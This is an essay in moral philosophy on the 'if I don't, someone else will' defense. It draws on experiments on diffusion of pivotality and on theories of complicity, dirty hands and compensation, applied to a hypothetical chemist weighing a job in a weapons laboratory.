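In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), Falk, Neuber and Szech came closer to testing the replacement excuse. They put 128 people into groups of eight and gave each group eight mice. Each member privately chose whether to take €10, and if anyone did, all eight mice died. In the groups, 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% of 124 people who each decided alone whether one mouse would die. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Everyone chose only once, so repetition cannot explain the result. The solo figures match those from 2013 exactly, so the two papers probably share a comparison group and aren't independent findings.

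None of the mice in the groups survived, but they would almost certainly have died even if the excuse had changed nobody's behaviour. A group's mice survived only if all eight people refused the money. If each person's chance of taking it had stayed at 46%, the chance of all eight refusing would have been 0.54⁸, or less than 1%. The excuse seems to have changed the behaviour of about one person in eight.

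Falk and colleagues explain the choice with a short calculation. Let *p* be a person's chance of being decisive, which he is only if the other seven all refuse. Let *c* be how much the deaths of the mice would trouble him, measured against the pleasure of getting €10. If he takes the money, he gains 1 and loses *c*. If he refuses, he still loses *c* whenever someone else takes it, which costs him (1 − *p*) × *c* on average. Someone who looks only at consequences therefore takes the money if

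c ≤ 1 ÷ p

A person who is certain to be decisive takes the €10 only if the deaths trouble him no more than the money pleases him. If his chance of being decisive is 10%, he takes it even if the deaths trouble him up to ten times as much as the money pleases him. This is the no-difference version of the defense, with *p* as the chance that nobody else fills the place. The calculation also explains how bad behaviour can spread. A few people would take the money even if they were deciding alone. Their presence makes everyone else less likely to be decisive, so some people with slightly stronger scruples take it too, which lowers the chance further for those who remain.

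People's choices roughly fitted the theory. The less likely they thought they were to be decisive, the more often they took the money. Yet about 18% of those who were sure they could not save the mice still turned the money down. Falk and colleagues estimate from this pattern that only 8.9% of people would let eight mice die for €10 if the decision were theirs alone. That estimate is shaky because it assumes that how much people care about mice is unrelated to what they expect of others, when kind people may well expect others to be kinder.

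A repeat of the experiment used 481 new participants and a charity for children with cancer. People who decided alone could keep €10 or have €15 go to the charity, and 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, one person keeping the €10 was enough to cancel a joint donation of €120. There, 58.3% kept the €10, and none of the 15 groups gave anything. After learning the result, the groups played again, and the share who kept the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points. Among people who decided alone, the share barely changed in a second round.

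People don't seem to have exaggerated their own powerlessness to make the choice easier. Their predictions of how likely a group member was to be decisive were very similar to those of 87 outsiders who had nothing to gain from the excuse. Both they and the outsiders overestimated that chance, which was really about 0.2%, given how often people took the money.

In another version, the members of 30 groups took turns and saw what earlier members had done. Of the 87 people who could still save the donation, 28 took the money. That is about a third, a smaller share than among people who decided alone, although the larger donation may have encouraged them to hold out. Only two donations survived, and 72.1% of all 240 people took the money. That share makes behaviour look worst in this version, but it includes 153 people whose turn came after someone had already destroyed the donation. Of these,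 145 took the money, which by then cost the charity nothing.

The share of people going first who took the money rose from 43.3% in the first round to 76.7% in the second. Most of those who had held back in the first round had seen someone after them destroy the donation.

### Does a social norm hold the excuse back?

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, tested whether people use "if I don't do it, someone else will" to justify selfish choices, and whether a shared belief that the choice is wrong stops them. Their account of the results has become more cautious. In a 2015 talk abstract, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling reported that the possibility of replacement made no difference to people when a clear norm condemned the act. The 2017 working paper, which has the same title as the article, described a "clear pattern" in which the excuse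 made people more selfish only where no such norm existed. The published article says only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the effect.

The charity experiment in Bonn is hard to reconcile with the bolder versions of the claim that norms stop the excuse from working. When Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir asked 62 people how most others would rate taking 20 francs at the expense of a leprosy operation, 61 expected them to call it inappropriate. If people in Bonn felt the same way about taking money at the expense of children with cancer, the norm did not stop the excuse from working there. Perhaps the norm was weaker because the donation was smaller, or perhaps norms lose their effect when seven other people can each ruin the outcome. Falk and colleagues asked participants what they expected others to do, but not what they thought others would approve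 of, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

Norms may also change once people have the excuse. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, includes a survey experiment with the economist Alexander Danzer in which people chose between money for themselves and lower carbon dioxide emissions. They made more selfish choices when they could assume that others would consume whatever they gave up. They also came to think that selfish choices were more common and more acceptable. A different excuse, that the product would otherwise go to waste, had an even stronger effect. If excuses also change norms outside surveys, a norm against some kind of harmful work could weaken as more people defend the work by saying that someone else would do it.

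In a second experiment, Holzmann had people buy products that caused emissions, either as the only consumer in a market or as one of two. Emissions were higher with two consumers, apparently because one bought what the other didn't buy, not because people expected to be replaced. Participants then voted on a carbon price. Sharing the market reduced support for it by five percentage points, but only if the revenue went into the general state budget. This is slight evidence that the excuse makes people less willing to accept a rule that would bind everyone.

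### How observers judge replaceable people

People who use the defense usually hope that others will accept it. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) studied how observers assign responsibility to someone who could easily have been replaced. In each of three experiments, half of the 100 participants read about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor, who all contribute equally. The village might have several spare carpenters but no spare tailor. Participants rated how responsible each person was for the finished ship, from 0 to 100.

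Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that ratings would fall as the chance of finding a replacement rose. If each possible replacement has some probability *p* of being available, then

chance of replacement = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) …

If three spare carpenters are each 75% likely to be free, there is a 98% chance that at least one can take over. If each is only 25% likely to be free, the chance is 58%. Someone who defends a harmful job by pointing to a queue of applicants can do the same calculation, as long as the applicants decide independently. Even with a long queue, there may be a good chance that nobody takes the job if each applicant is unlikely to accept it.

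As predicted, people held a craftsman less responsible when someone else could have replaced him. In the first experiment, his rating in the fitted model was about 88 points if nobody could have replaced him and about 60 if someone certainly would have. The first available replacement lowered the rating more than later ones did. The effects were smaller in the second experiment, which also varied how busy the replacements were. A craftsman with four readily available replacements averaged 63 points, and one with four busy replacements averaged 70. In the first experiment, though, the ratings of 18 of the 50 people who judged craftsmen better fit the simple view that equal contributions deserve equal responsibility, whether or not anyone could be replaced.

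These ratings probably measure how much something contributed to the result, so they are not good evidence that having a replacement reduces blame. The other half of the participants rated gears in a machine and also gave lower ratings to parts that had spares, though nobody thinks a gear is guilty. Every outcome was also good. Wu and Gerstenberg expect the same pattern for bad outcomes and cite the mouse experiments in support, but those experiments concern people's willingness to take the money, which is different from whether they escape blame for taking it.

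### True excuses and bad results

Experiments can show that the excuse makes harm more common, and perhaps that norms restrain it. That is a reason to be careful about offering or accepting it. But experiments can't show whether a particular person was justified in using it. In the version of the charity experiment where people took turns, 145 people took the money after the donation was gone, so they were right that refusing would save nothing. The 72.1% includes them along with the 28 who destroyed a donation and couldn't truthfully say that.

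These results apply even less to the lesser-evil version of the excuse, because in the mouse and charity groups a replacement would do exactly the same harm. Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, made the stronger claim in October 2016, when MPs wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia. He told them that other Western countries with fewer scruples would quickly fill the gap. Falk and colleagues suspect that such claims are often mere excuses, but whether Johnson's was one depends on what those countries would have sold and on what terms.

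In every charity group where everyone chose at once, at least two people took the money. So each of them could truthfully say that refusing would have made no difference, and together they cost the charity €1,800. Their excuse was true only because others in the group took the money too. A strict consequentialist can accept that no individual taker did wrong and still think that the group needed some way to bind its members. Others will say that each taker was partly to blame, however many there were. Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison for his part in concealing losses, took that view of himself. If he had refused, he said, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

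## If the defense succeeds, what blame or debt remains?

Fastow blamed himself although he believed Enron would have found someone else. His self-blame is easy to accept, because concealing losses was wrong whoever did it. The question is harder when the defense succeeds and the actor was right, or at least permitted, to take the job. He might still deserve some blame for the harm, or owe something to the people who suffer it. A person can owe something without deserving blame. For example, a driver who swerves into a garden wall to avoid a child has done the right thing, but most people would expect him (or his insurer) to pay for the wall.

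### Taking part without making a difference

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in his book *Complicity* (2000) that people can be accountable for harm that would have happened without them. Under his Complicity Principle, quoted in Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong that others do is accountable for it "independently of the actual difference" they make.

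One of Kutz's examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 8,000 men flew in 1,000 bombers, and Levine writes in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that just as many people would have died if only 999 had flown. Every crewman could therefore say that he made no difference. If that cleared each of them, none of the men who flew would be accountable for the deaths of many thousands of civilians. Kutz holds them accountable because each meant to play his part in the raid. He compares this with a picnic for which one friend buys the wine and another the cheese. Each shops for the sake of the picnic, so each can say "we had a picnic", though neither brought all of it.

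Kutz also describes a researcher, Miriam, in much the same position as George. She leans towards pacifism but works in a university laboratory on research that the US Defense Department funds and that will probably end up in weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the project the Defense Department is funding, and that she could not sincerely believe otherwise. Pauer-Studer thinks he underestimates how well people deceive themselves. She would ask instead whether a person's description of their job fits the aims and rules of the organisation they work for. A basketball player who commits a foul is still playing basketball, but someone who rejects the rules altogether is not. By this test, George could not call himself a chemist who just happens to work in a weapons laboratory, because his job exists to serve the weapons programme.

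Kutz's principle does not show how much blame George deserves. George might take the job to slow the research down, while his rival would take it to speed it up, and both would be participating intentionally. Luban, in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, observes that Kutz mostly asks whether someone is culpable at all, and that Kutz's book does not deal with people who join a wrongful enterprise to make it less bad. People who use the lesser-evil version claim to be doing that.

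### How complicit would George be?

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor at Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that contributing to someone else's wrong is always wrong in itself, but may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. In a later summary with the same title (Lepora and Goodin, 2017), they distinguish accomplices from partners, who commit a wrong together and each bear full responsibility for it. An accomplice makes a secondary contribution, and his blame depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible he is for contributing to it, how much he contributes, and how far he shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

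George would be helping to develop chemical and biological weapons. Few wrongs could be worse than a government using them on people. The wrong would be much smaller if they stayed in storage, though developing them would still put people at risk.

George's responsibility depends on what he knows and how freely he acts. He knows what the laboratory does and opposes it, so he cannot plead ignorance. He badly needs the money, but nobody is forcing him to accept the job. He is therefore responsible, though a little less so than a man with other offers.

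His contribution is harder to judge because it has several parts, which Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) list in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*. George would be a long way from the final harm, since other people would have to build the weapon, order its use and release the gas. He would also be reluctantly following a plan that others had made. But his research would be difficult to reverse, because the people at the laboratory couldn't unlearn what he discovered. The availability of a replacement mainly affects how central his contribution is, since a chemist who is easy to replace is less important to the programme than the only person who can do the work.

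George hardly shares the programme's purpose. He would go to work wanting it to fail, while his rival might want it to succeed.

Lepora and Goodin combine the factors in a formula, which Reagle sets out in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1. George might score 0.8 for responsibility, 0.9 for badness, 0.2 for contribution and 0 for shared purpose, which gives 0.14. His rival, who has no excuse and works harder, might score 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5, which gives 0.77. These scores are invented to illustrate the formula, and nobody knows how to measure the factors. On these scores, the rival deserves more than five times as much blame as George, mostly because he wants the weapons. If he didn't want them, he would score 0.27, less than twice George's total.

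Badness appears only in the first half of the formula, so taken literally, it oddly implies that wholeheartedly sharing the purpose of a petty theft adds as much blame as wholeheartedly sharing the purpose of a massacre. But the formula does allow George to be much less guilty than his rival without being innocent. If he doesn't share the programme's purpose, he escapes blame entirely only when one of the other three factors is zero. The obvious candidate is his contribution, which might be zero because he has a replacement.

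### Causing harm that would have happened anyway

Someone who makes a discovery causes it, even if another person would have made it in their place. Suppose George takes a weapons job that a rival would otherwise have taken, and discovers how to make a nerve gas last longer in the open air. The rival would have made the same discovery, but he is working elsewhere and has discovered nothing. If George did not cause the discovery, then nobody did, which is absurd.

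Luban discusses Bernhard Lösener, an official who helped draft Nazi Germany's Nuremberg Laws while trying to narrow them. Whether or not we excuse someone who says another person would have done the same or worse, Luban argues, we can't deny that he caused what happened: "Somebody did it, and it was him." Luban thinks Lösener both contributed to the persecution and reduced it, and that neither effect cancels the other.

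George's case is simpler than that of the Dresden crews. Their bombs all fell, so it is hard to say which crew caused which deaths. Philosophers disagree about whether an accomplice has to cause anything. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that he does. On this view, someone who gives a burglar tools is an accomplice only if the tools help, though the burglar might have managed without them. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, replies that it is enough if the help might have made a difference, as when someone gives a burglar a spare set of tools that he never uses. Kutz is mainly concerned with the American government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending harsh interrogation after September 2001. He thinks much of the abuse would probably have happened without their approval, and some of it may have come before they wrote anything, but he still considers them morally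 tainted. This disagreement would matter to George only if the laboratory never used his results.

Even if George causes harm, having a replacement may reduce his blame. Gardner discusses an arms dealer who says "If I don't do it, somebody else will." The dealer makes sales that his competitors would otherwise have made. Gardner argues that these don't cancel out, because the dealer has to answer for his own sales in a way that he doesn't have to answer for theirs. He can cite his competitors' sales in his defense only if he went into the business to prevent those sales, and hardly any arms dealers do.

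Gardner's condition rules out the no-difference version almost completely, since preventing someone else's harm is a poor reason for doing the same harm oneself. It also excludes many people who use the lesser-evil version. If George took the job for the money and was relieved to learn afterwards that his rival would have been worse, he couldn't justify himself by pointing to the rival.

This argument is more convincing about blame than about whether George should take the job. People who might breathe the gas have reason to prefer him to his rival, whatever his motives. But our judgment of George should depend heavily on whether he was trying to protect them.

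George's blame also depends on what he does once he has the job. Stanbury and colleagues studied a less dramatic case, doctors at fertility clinics that push expensive treatments with little evidence behind them. They argue that people who knowingly contribute to a problem deserve some blame for that, but whether they deserve blame overall depends on how they respond, for instance by challenging the practice, reducing their own part in it, or at least admitting and explaining their role. On this view, George's replaceability can't settle how much blame he deserves on the day he accepts the job, because he hasn't yet done anything about the harm.

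### Dirty hands

The American political theorist Michael Walzer thought that a person could do exactly the right thing and still be guilty. He called this problem "dirty hands", a phrase he took from the title of a play by Jean-Paul Sartre (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Problem of Dirty Hands*). Walzer's *Political Action* (1973), the essay that made the phrase famous, describes a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. Terrorists have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the colonial capital, set to explode within a day, and his forces have captured a rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician orders the man tortured, even though he believes that torture is always wrong and said so angrily during his campaign.

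Walzer thinks a politician may be right to do something harmful, but that it isn't enough to feel sad afterwards, like a soldier who regrets killing in a just war. Walzer says the politician has committed a moral crime and should believe himself guilty. If he only pretended his hands were clean, he would be nothing more than a politician. Bernard Williams had similarly written a year earlier that many people can recognise that an act is the best thing to do on the whole and yet involves doing something wrong. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder.

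Walzer also wanted the politician to face a penalty, and he compared three views of what it might be. Machiavelli taught rulers how to do bad things for good ends but mentioned no penalty, and his successful prince presumably enjoys his glory. The sociologist Max Weber described a leader who suffers for what he has done. Walzer distrusted this view because such a man "himself fixes the price he pays", and may be a hypocrite. He preferred a less extreme form of an idea from a play by Albert Camus, in which Russian assassins kill for a just cause and then accept execution. On this view, a definite crime should have a definite penalty, after which the guilty man's hands are as clean as they can be. But Walzer admitted that nobody is in a position to punish politicians for crimes they were right to commit.

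Jim fits this account well, since he would rightly consider the shooting terrible in any other circumstances. George is less clearly right to take the job, but if he is, his opposition to chemical weapons gives him a reason for guilt that his rival lacks.

It seems unfair that the man with scruples should feel worse than the man without them. Walzer accepted this and thought that scruples qualify people for dirty work. In his other example, a candidate can win an important election only by promising school building contracts to a corrupt local party boss. Walzer says we want this candidate to make the deal because he hates making it. The older chemist wanted George for much the same reason.

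### Is there anything to atone for?

The obvious objection is that a person who did the right thing has nothing to atone for. If the politician was right to order the torture, he made a hard decision well, and others should comfort him instead of asking him to feel guilty. Walzer considered three forms of this objection, all from utilitarians.

The simplest view is that people should judge each choice only by its circumstances and likely results. On this view, someone who chooses carefully may make a mistake, but he can't commit a crime by choosing the best option. Walzer answered that nobody makes moral decisions in isolation. We share rules with other people and have to explain ourselves to them when we break one.

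A more sophisticated utilitarian accepts that there are rules but treats them as guidelines that summarise what has usually worked. On this view, someone who breaks a guideline for a good reason can be proud of it. Walzer replied that people don't talk as if this were true. When Hamlet says "I must be cruel only to be kind", he defends how he treats his mother but still calls it cruel.

The third form comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought guilt was useful because people who feel it will not break good rules too easily. But as Walzer pointed out, a man who comes to believe that his guilt is merely useful will probably stop feeling it. And if he really is innocent, it is cruel to encourage him to suffer.

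These replies show that the utilitarian account doesn't fit how people think and feel, but they don't show that people are right. The philosopher Stephen de Wijze, whom Tillyris quotes in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, takes such guilt as a sign that morality makes demands on us that really conflict, and denies that it is a "vestige of primitive moral sensibility". But a utilitarian can say the feeling is just a habit, like the guilt of Glover's atheist who lies in bed on a Sunday.

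Walzer had a better test for separating real guilt from habit. Armies sometimes load a few of a firing squad's rifles with blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he has killed anyone. If the execution is just, the blanks spare soldiers who have done nothing wrong some needless distress. But suppose a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part anyway, for an important political reason. If the chance that he fired a blank is enough to comfort him, he can't have taken his belief very seriously. The replaceability defense can offer the same kind of comfort. If George stops worrying about chemical weapons as soon as he hears that a rival would do the work instead, he probably didn't oppose them as strongly as he thought.

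It is easier to argue that a debt remains than that guilt does. The tortured prisoner's injuries need treating whether or not the politician was right, and the people saved from the bombs do not bear those injuries for him. In a footnote, Walzer mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's suggestion that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may have a "duty to make reparations", which Nozick did not call guilt. Even a strict consequentialist can accept such a duty, because people who have to pay for the damage they do will check more carefully that it is necessary.

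### The hiker in the cabin

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard example of a debt without guilt, which Christie (2006) retells in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin. He stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Nobody would expect him to freeze to death outside, so he is justified, but Feinberg thought the hiker must still compensate the owner.

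Feinberg relied on a distinction that seems to come from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You infringe someone's right whenever you act against it, but you violate it only if acting against it is wrong. The hiker infringes the owner's right to his furniture but doesn't violate it, because he has a good enough reason. The owner still has that right, though, so the hiker has to pay for what he used. If he refuses, he does violate the owner's rights.

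Lawyers often use a Minnesota case to support the view that someone can be right to cause harm and still have to pay for it. A violent storm caught the steamship *Reynolds* at a dock just after it had unloaded. The crew kept it tied up, replacing the ropes as they broke, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 in damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court (1910) found that the crew were right to stay but that the ship's owners had to pay for the damage. The court compared the owners to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but has to pay for it when he can.

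Christie thinks philosophers have given this case far too much weight. No lives were in danger, so the remark about the starving man wasn't needed to decide it. Two judges also dissented because they considered the damage an act of God. He believes most legal authority is against making people pay for property they destroy to save a life. If so, the law gives Feinberg little support, and he has to rely on the widespread feeling that the hiker should pay.

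Christie's view gives little support to someone who takes a harmful job for the salary. Feinberg would permit the hiker to do the damage and require him to pay for it, but Christie denies that people may sacrifice someone else's property just to protect their own property or finances, even if they pay for it afterwards.

### Victims who would have suffered anyway

An important difference between the cabin and George's case is that the owner would still have his furniture if the hiker had stayed outside. But when the replaceability defense is true, the victims would have been no better off if the actor had refused.

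Compensation usually aims to make victims as well off as they would have been if the wrongdoer had not acted. If the chemist does 90 units of harm but keeps out a rival who would certainly have done 100, his victims are 10 units better off than they would have been without him. By this measure, he owes them no compensation and may even deserve their thanks.

But the first hiker should pay for the chairs he burned, even if someone else would have burned them. Suppose a second hiker was a few minutes behind him and would have eaten the same food and burned the same chairs, but a rescue party found him on the path. The second hiker owes nothing, since he never reached the cabin. If the first hiker also owes nothing because the furniture was doomed anyway, the owner has to bear the whole loss just because two people needed his furniture instead of one, which can't be right.

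So the better comparison is with what would have happened if nobody had done the harm. By that measure, the chemist is answerable for his share of the 90 units, and having a rival doesn't reduce that share.

This conclusion needs a limit, because people sometimes do damage for someone else's benefit. Suppose a passer-by breaks the cabin's window to put out a fire inside. The owner would be unreasonable to charge him for the glass, because he broke it for the owner's sake and gained nothing from it. *Private Necessity* (Sussmann, 1967) similarly distinguishes a "public champion" who pulls down a house to stop a fire from spreading through a town from someone who harms an innocent person to protect his own interests. If the town benefits from the demolition, it seems fairest for the town to pay. The Minnesota Supreme Court likewise said that the owner must be compensated when public necessity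 requires taking private property.

Jim is a public champion who gains nothing by shooting, and the captain, who arranged the situation, owes the dead man's family far more than Jim does. It would be strange to make Jim pay compensation. Feinberg discussed a different case, in which an attacker uses a child as a shield and his intended victim can defend himself only by killing the child. He suggested that the intended victim should pay compensation for the child's death. But that man kills to save his own life, whereas Jim was never in danger.

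George has mixed motives. He resembles the man who breaks the window so far as he takes the job to protect people from his rival, but he also wants the salary, and to that extent he resembles the hiker and owes something for the harm he does. A government that used the gas would still owe its victims much more than George would. His share should be small, in line with his contribution, but he would still owe it if the government refused to pay.

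Someone who relies on the no-difference version can't say he took part to protect others. He takes part because he would lose something by refusing, so he is always in the hiker's position. For example, if four members of one of the charity groups in Bonn each kept €10 and the lost €120 were split equally among them, each would owe €30, three times what he gained.

People can owe more than money. Levine thinks nobody should accuse a Dresden crewman of homicide, but that a crewman who didn't care what had happened would be morally defective. He suggests that the crews owed regret, memory, confession and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. An apology is more awkward for someone who thinks he acted rightly, because apologising usually means wishing you had acted differently. Jim can't honestly tell the dead man's family that he wishes he had. He can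 tell them what he did and why, admit that the man had done nothing to deserve it, and listen if they are angry. George can't sincerely apologise for his research while he is still doing it, unless he is trying to find a way out.

### Giving up the profit

Compensation depends on what the victims lost, so the actor may owe none if they lost nothing because he did the work instead of someone else. He could still have a duty to give up his profit, since that duty would depend on what he gained.

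The hiker has to replace the furniture, but he doesn't have to give up the benefit he got from it, which was his life. The owners of the *Reynolds* paid $500 for the dock and kept the ship. A duty to surrender profit therefore needs another basis, and Gardner mentions a plausible one. If a country builds its roads and ports with slave labour, foreign companies that use them to increase their profits arguably commit a further wrong by taking advantage of the first. Similarly, someone who earns extra money from a weapons programme that he considers wrong is benefiting from it as well as contributing to it.

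How much George should give up depends on what counts as profit. It makes more sense to count only what he earns above the ordinary pay for similar work than to count his whole salary. If the laboratory pays him £40,000 and harmless laboratories pay chemists like him £30,000, he should give up the extra £10,000. If it pays no more than they do, he has no profit to give up. One could argue that his whole salary is profit because he has no other job, but surrendering all of it would leave his family as poor as before, and he could hardly afford to stay in the job and keep his rival out.

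A duty to give up the profit would take away most of the appeal of the no-difference version of the defense, which depends on the actor having something to gain. That is awkward for an arms company, but it isn't a good objection to the duty. The company argued that its sales hurt nobody who would otherwise have been safe, which doesn't explain why it should keep the money. A government might have a better answer if it was protecting its workers' jobs and not just a profit.

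Gardner's condition requires the actor to have taken the position in order to prevent something worse. Outsiders can't easily check his motives, but they have some reason to believe him if he gives away the extra pay. Doing so also answers part of Walzer's complaint about people who set their own penalties, because the amount he gives up is measured against ordinary wages, which he didn't choose.

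Someone who gives the money to charity has given up his profit, but he hasn't paid his victims. If the owners of the *Reynolds* had given $5,000 to a sailors' hospital, they would still have owed the dock owner $500. MacAskill's donating professional would likewise still owe her victims, however many lives her donations save. The debt remains even if, as a consequentialist may object, the money would do more good buying malaria nets. Most people's rent might do more good that way too, but we don't usually let tenants give it to charity instead of paying the landlord.

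Sometimes nobody can identify the victims. A chemist can't know who will breathe a gas that no army has used yet, and an oil company can't find everyone its share of the pollution has harmed. In such cases a donation may be the closest thing to repayment, but the donor should choose the charity with the victims in mind. George could pay for treatment for people injured by chemical weapons. Sophie, the petrochemical engineer, could help people suffering from climate change.

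The donor also must not count the same money twice. If Sophie needs to give away £10,000 a year to make her job acceptable at all, that £10,000 already counts as the benefit that outweighs the harm. Anything she owes to the people she harms has to come out of the rest of her salary.

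## Why would relying on the defense create duties?

Besides having to make up for the harm afterwards, George has duties while he works in the laboratory. Some of these seem to come from the argument he used to justify taking the job.

What people owe usually depends on the facts, whatever they say about them, so it is odd that relying on a defense could create duties. George's research is equally dangerous whether or not he says that a rival would do it faster.

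### Taking part and making the argument

This objection is mostly right. A person relies on the replaceability defense by taking part in harmful work that nothing else would justify, and George can do that without ever mentioning his rival. The most important duties come from taking part in such work. But making the argument also creates a few duties, which apply even to people who do no harmful work.

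A newspaper columnist might defend Britain's arms exports by saying that other countries would otherwise fill the orders. She sells no arms, so she can't have a duty to sell fewer, but if a reader asks how she knows this, she ought to have an answer. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (1991) explains that we can ask anyone who presents an argument to show that its premises are true. If someone makes a premise true by his own choices, we can also ask him to justify making it true. A French minister who takes Britain's orders therefore has to explain why he does, whereas the columnist only has to show that France would take them.

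So the columnist has the burden of proof, because she is defending something that would normally be wrong. Her readers don't have to show that France would refuse. A minister who signs export licences because of the same claim needs much better evidence than she does, and he has officials who can collect it.

People who make the argument also have to be consistent. A company that tells a regulator that any competitor could make its product shouldn't tell investors that no competitor can. Someone who says he is joining a weapons laboratory only to keep out a worse chemist should welcome a decision to leave the post empty.

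These duties are real but small. If George's serious duties depended on making the argument, he could avoid them by taking the job and saying nothing.

### Checking that the premises still hold

The defense gives George a permission that lasts only as long as certain facts remain true. He may take the job if his rival would otherwise have it. If the rival emigrates and nobody else wants the post, George loses that permission, even if he doesn't know this has happened.

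How carefully someone must check that a conditional permission applies depends on how bad the act would be if the condition were false. Someone may take the last biscuit if nobody else wants it, and a glance round the table is enough. But a driver may reverse out of a garage only if there is no child behind the car, so she has to look properly. Research on nerve gas is more like the driver's case, because a mistake about the condition could lead to serious harm.

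George also has to keep checking. If he does 90 units of harm a year to his rival's 100, George breaks even at a 90% chance of replacement. On his first day he knows that the rival would take the job and that nobody else would. Each year there is a 5% chance that the rival settles into other work for good. The chance that he is still available after *n* years is

0.95ⁿ

which is about 90% after two years and 86% after three. By then George is adding about 4 units of harm a year on average. A phone call would tell him whether he is really preventing 10 units or adding 90.

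If George would stay no matter what he heard, the call is pointless, but he also isn't relying on the defense. He is staying for some other reason, and he needs to show that that reason is good enough.

### Saving one child instead of two

Suppose George checks, and the rival is still waiting. It may seem that George can now do anything up to 100 units of harm, because he was free to refuse the job and refusing would have led to 100 units.

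Philosophers have debated similar reasoning about sweatshops. *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* (2016) sets out the argument. Many people think an employer may refuse to deal with a poor worker. If so, and if a deal that benefits both sides can't be morally worse than no deal, the employer may offer any terms that benefit both and that the worker freely accepts.

In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton published a case that casts doubt on this way of thinking. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child by holding open a small escape route, or save both by holding open a bigger one. Holding open either route will crush both your arms, and you will lose them.

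Hardly anyone thinks you must give up your arms for strangers, so you may do nothing. But if you are going to lose your arms saving one child anyway, leaving the second to die seems clearly wrong. So saving only one child is wrong even though doing nothing, which is worse for the children, is permissible.

In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz explains this by separating moral reasons from prerogatives, which here are permissions to avoid a sacrifice. You must do something only if the reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for each alternative. Suppose you could save one child or two, and would lose your arms either way. The reasons for saving each child are worth 10, and your prerogative to keep your arms is worth 30. You may do nothing, because that prerogative outweighs the 20 for saving both children. You may not save just one, because the reasons for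 doing so are worth only 10 and no prerogative adds to them, since you would still lose your arms.

In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019), Pummer also thinks that saving only one is wrong. His later book, *The Rules of Rescue*, explains this much as Muñoz does, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On this view, you have a strong enough "permitting reason" to do nothing, but not to save the smaller number.

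You can be free to stay out of a deal without being free to offer any deal you like. Muñoz uses prerogatives to explain a case of this, an example of exploitation he takes from Horton. Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You may keep your money, but you may not offer it in exchange for 100 days' work in your sweatshop, sixteen hours a day without breaks, even if Bob would rather accept than go blind.

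The same goes for George. Suppose the laboratory lets him choose between two projects with the same pay and hours, one that would do 99 units of harm and one that would do 60. If he chooses the worse one, he still does less harm than his rival would have done. But the rival only gives George a reason to be in the laboratory, not a reason to do the extra 39 units of harm.

George's duty is stronger than the rescuer's, because the rescuer gives something up to help people, while George earns a salary for work that may hurt them. Muñoz notes that people widely agree that nobody has a prerogative to enrich himself by violating other people's rights, such as the right not to suffer harm. If a rescuer who sacrifices his arms still has to choose the better option, George surely does too.

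Horton has also defended a simpler principle, which Muñoz quotes. Under this principle, it is wrong not to spare someone a significant harm if you can do so without making yourself or anyone else worse off and without breaking any moral constraint. This would oblige George to choose the safer project, with no need to compare his choice to a rescue. Muñoz suggests that some people will find the principle too strict, because it might oblige them to donate bone marrow if they were fully compensated. That worry hardly applies to George, because choosing the safer project doesn't require him to give up any part of his body.

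Sometimes the less harmful option endangers different people. Pummer considers a version of the rescue in which you can save either one child or five others, with the same sacrifice either way. He thinks it would still be wrong to save the one, but admits that this is less intuitive. It is even harder to be sure about harmful work, because if George's safer project would endanger a village that the other project would not, the villagers can complain that he has moved the danger onto them.

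### The next best thing

Horton's case has an awkward consequence. If doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, it seems that someone willing to save only one ought to let both die. Similarly, if George refused the safer project, he would apparently have to resign and let his rival replace him.

Horton avoids this by making your duty depend on what you are willing to do. If you are willing to lose your arms for one child, you can't give that loss as a reason for not saving both. So you ought to save both and, failing that, save one.

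Pummer sees two difficulties with Horton's view. First, if being willing to make a sacrifice for others always makes it a duty, nobody who makes one does more than duty requires. Second, the view seems too kind to selfish people. Suppose two people each leave the children to die. One was willing to help but in the end couldn't bring himself to give up his arms, and the other was never willing. On Horton's view, only the first has done wrong. By the same reasoning, a chemist with some conscience might owe more than one with none.

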